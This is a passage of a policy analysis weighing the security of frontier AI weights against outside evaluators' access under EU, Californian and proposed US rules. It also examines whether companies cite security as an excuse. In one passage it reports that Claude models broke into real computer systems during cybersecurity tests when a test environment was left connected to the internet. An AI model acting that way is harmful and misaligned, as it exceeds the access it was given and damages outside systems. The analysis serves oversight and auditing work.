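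At the federal level, the United States has the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to dates for carrying it out.

| Rules | Force | Security | Outside access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
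| EU AI Act and code of practice | Law, with a voluntary code | The company states which attackers it aims to stop, including insiders and outside attackers without state backing | Qualified independent evaluators test the model, with some exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | The company publishes how it secures unreleased weights | The company publishes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks |
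| White House accord | Voluntary | Minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027 | Outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |

Neither the European code nor the Californian law gives security or access priority over the other. The code comes closest to addressing the conflict. It requires companies that give evaluators access to consider how this could affect the model's security and to take suitable precautions. Security therefore affects how a company provides access, but isn't a general excuse for providing none. A company may go without outside evaluators only if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none, and neither exception concerns theft.

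To count as "qualified", an evaluator must have suitable information security of its own. A company could therefore reject a small university lab for inadequate security, and might well be right to do so.

The code is also vague about how deep access must be. Charnock and colleagues note that "appropriate" access can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and they match these to their three access levels. A company could then comply by providing AL1, which only lets outsiders query the model. Every RAND level allows queries, so the least demanding reading of European law is compatible even with SL5. Access and security would seriously conflict only if regulators came to expect AL3.

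The EU's AI Act may also fail to cover the hardest case, a model that a company uses only internally, because the Act applies to models that companies put on the market. For models on the market, the European Commission has had the power since August 2026 to run its own evaluations. For these evaluations, it can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means.

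The accord's priorities will be clearer once it has minimum standards, which could require auditors to see the models or only the paperwork. Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), by the news site Transformer, describes three proposals that would set up federal evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies. None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to begin.

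If the SAFE AI Act passed, a company preparing for SL5 would have to plan for resident government staff from the start. The law might conflict less with SL5 if those staff already held clearances.

### Should security come first?

The case for isolating models first and admitting outsiders later rests on how long isolation takes. Nevo argues that no existing facility can both make full use of a leading model and defend it against a top-priority state operation. Full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars and need government help. He wants the United States to build the option now and decide later whether to use it. Only vetted people needed to run the site could enter. He doesn't say that evaluators should stay out, but this rule would exclude interpretability researchers, since a data centre can run without them.

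The case for keeping outsiders away from a model until a secure site is finished is stronger if the company also holds back from using the model in the meantime. Supporters of isolation can argue that theft is permanent, while outsiders who are kept away for six months can still study the model afterwards. But if the company spends those months using the model to write code and run experiments, a hidden fault could do lasting damage before any outsider has looked for it. A company racing its competitors has a strong incentive to use the model during that time.

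Hurel and colleagues, who rated the risks of each kind of access for RUSI, object to treating access and security as a choice. They say developers restrict access because of security concerns, which leaves evaluators without the information they need to do their work well. They would give evaluators only the access a test requires, for a limited time, and have everyone plan on the assumption that a breach will happen. They would make the developer, the evaluator or both responsible for each safeguard.

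Giving researchers the minimum access they need is good advice for a company near SL3 that is defending against criminals. It is harder to apply to exploratory research, where nobody can say in advance what that minimum is.

Miles Brundage and colleagues make a different argument for access in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). The public can't tell whether a company's claims about its safety and security are true, and the company can't publish all the evidence because much of it is rightly confidential. So they propose giving independent auditors deep, secure access to unpublished information. Their four assurance levels range from a time-limited audit to continuous checks meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

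RAND rated Anthropic's security without seeing it, Anthropic disputed the rating, and the public can't tell who is right. If a company says that its high security level prevents it from admitting outsiders, people have to take its word, because only an outsider could check the claim.

A security auditor and a researcher studying the model also need different information. The auditor would read network plans, access logs and lists of who can approve a transfer, and wouldn't need activations or gradients. But those documents would be very useful to someone trying to steal the weights, so a security audit creates a risk of its own even if the auditor has no access to them.

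Security specialists seem to accept that trade. In the survey by Gekker and colleagues, protocols for auditing AI companies and systems came seventh in importance, and specifications for top-tier red-teaming (hiring people to test a system by attacking it) came second in cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's writers work for Irregular, which sells both services, as the paper discloses. Even Nevo, a strong supporter of SL5, wants government agencies to attack important AI systems every quarter, sometimes with an insider's credentials.

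The remaining position is that decisions should not depend on SL5, because nobody will reach it. Some of RAND's experts thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A blunter version is that companies could do much better but won't, because isolation and strict supplier control are so costly that a company would adopt something weaker and call it SL5.

Competition gives this view some support. Nevo argues that a company bears only a fraction of the harm a theft could cause, and that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind its rivals. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies could do much more and should have to. A legal requirement would change what companies are willing to adopt, so whether the "would never be adopted" forecast is right depends on politics as much as on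 engineering.

Giving up on SL5 would also help researchers less than it might seem, because remote access to internals already ends at SL4. A company has good reason to aim for SL4 anyway, since most state operations are the weaker kind that SL4 is meant to stop.

### Is security an excuse?

A company that refuses an outsider access may be protecting its weights, its know-how, its release date or its reputation, and it may be tempted to mention only the weights. Outsiders can check whether the restriction protects the weights and whether the company applies it to everyone, but they can't see the company's motive.

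Some restrictions do very little to protect the weights. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A short evaluation limits how long a login is exposed, but a thief may need only a day. Charnock and colleagues write that companies dislike longer evaluations because they take up employees' time and can interfere with the release schedule.

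Companies also give many outsiders access to their models when it suits them. ai.rud.is reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people who worked for Anthropic's feedback vendors, and whom only the vendors had vetted, exchanged about 133 million messages with its models while the filters against biological weapons were off. The missing filters were a mistake, but giving these workers access was ordinary business. A company that does this can't easily argue that a dozen evaluators sending queries would endanger its weights. It could still refuse to let evaluators study the model's internals, since the vendors' workers don't need that access to label answers.

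One case from summer 2026 looks more like a security measure. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models after Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. A third party had misconfigured the test environment, leaving it connected to the internet. Anthropic also briefly paused its own cybersecurity evaluations. By 31 August it had let outside evaluators resume, on condition that they used sealed environments with no internet access by default, kept API keys outside those environments and monitored every run. These rules are meant to keep the model from reaching systems outside the test, and do little to prevent theft of the weights. But Anthropic follows the same rules, and outside research can continue under them.

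Secrecy about security is harder to judge. Anthropic's August report lists ten measures that protect its weights, including limits on outgoing data and approval by two people. Anthropic redacted the report's caveats on six of them, and ai.rud.is points out that readers can't tell which six. A list of weak points would help a thief, but readers would also need it to know how good the security is. An auditor could read the caveats and publish only a verdict. SB 53 offers a weaker check by requiring companies that redact the documents they must publish to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and to keep the originals for five years.

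Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic about the break-ins. A follow-up letter from his office lists questions that the company did not fully answer, including whether the three incidents it disclosed were the only ones in the 141,006 test runs it had reviewed. The question is reasonable, but an incomplete answer shows that Anthropic used security as a pretext only if the company gave security as its reason.

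There seems to be no public case in which a company cited the security of its weights to turn away a critic and someone later showed that the reason was false. Such a case would be hard to document because the critic would probably need the access the company had refused.
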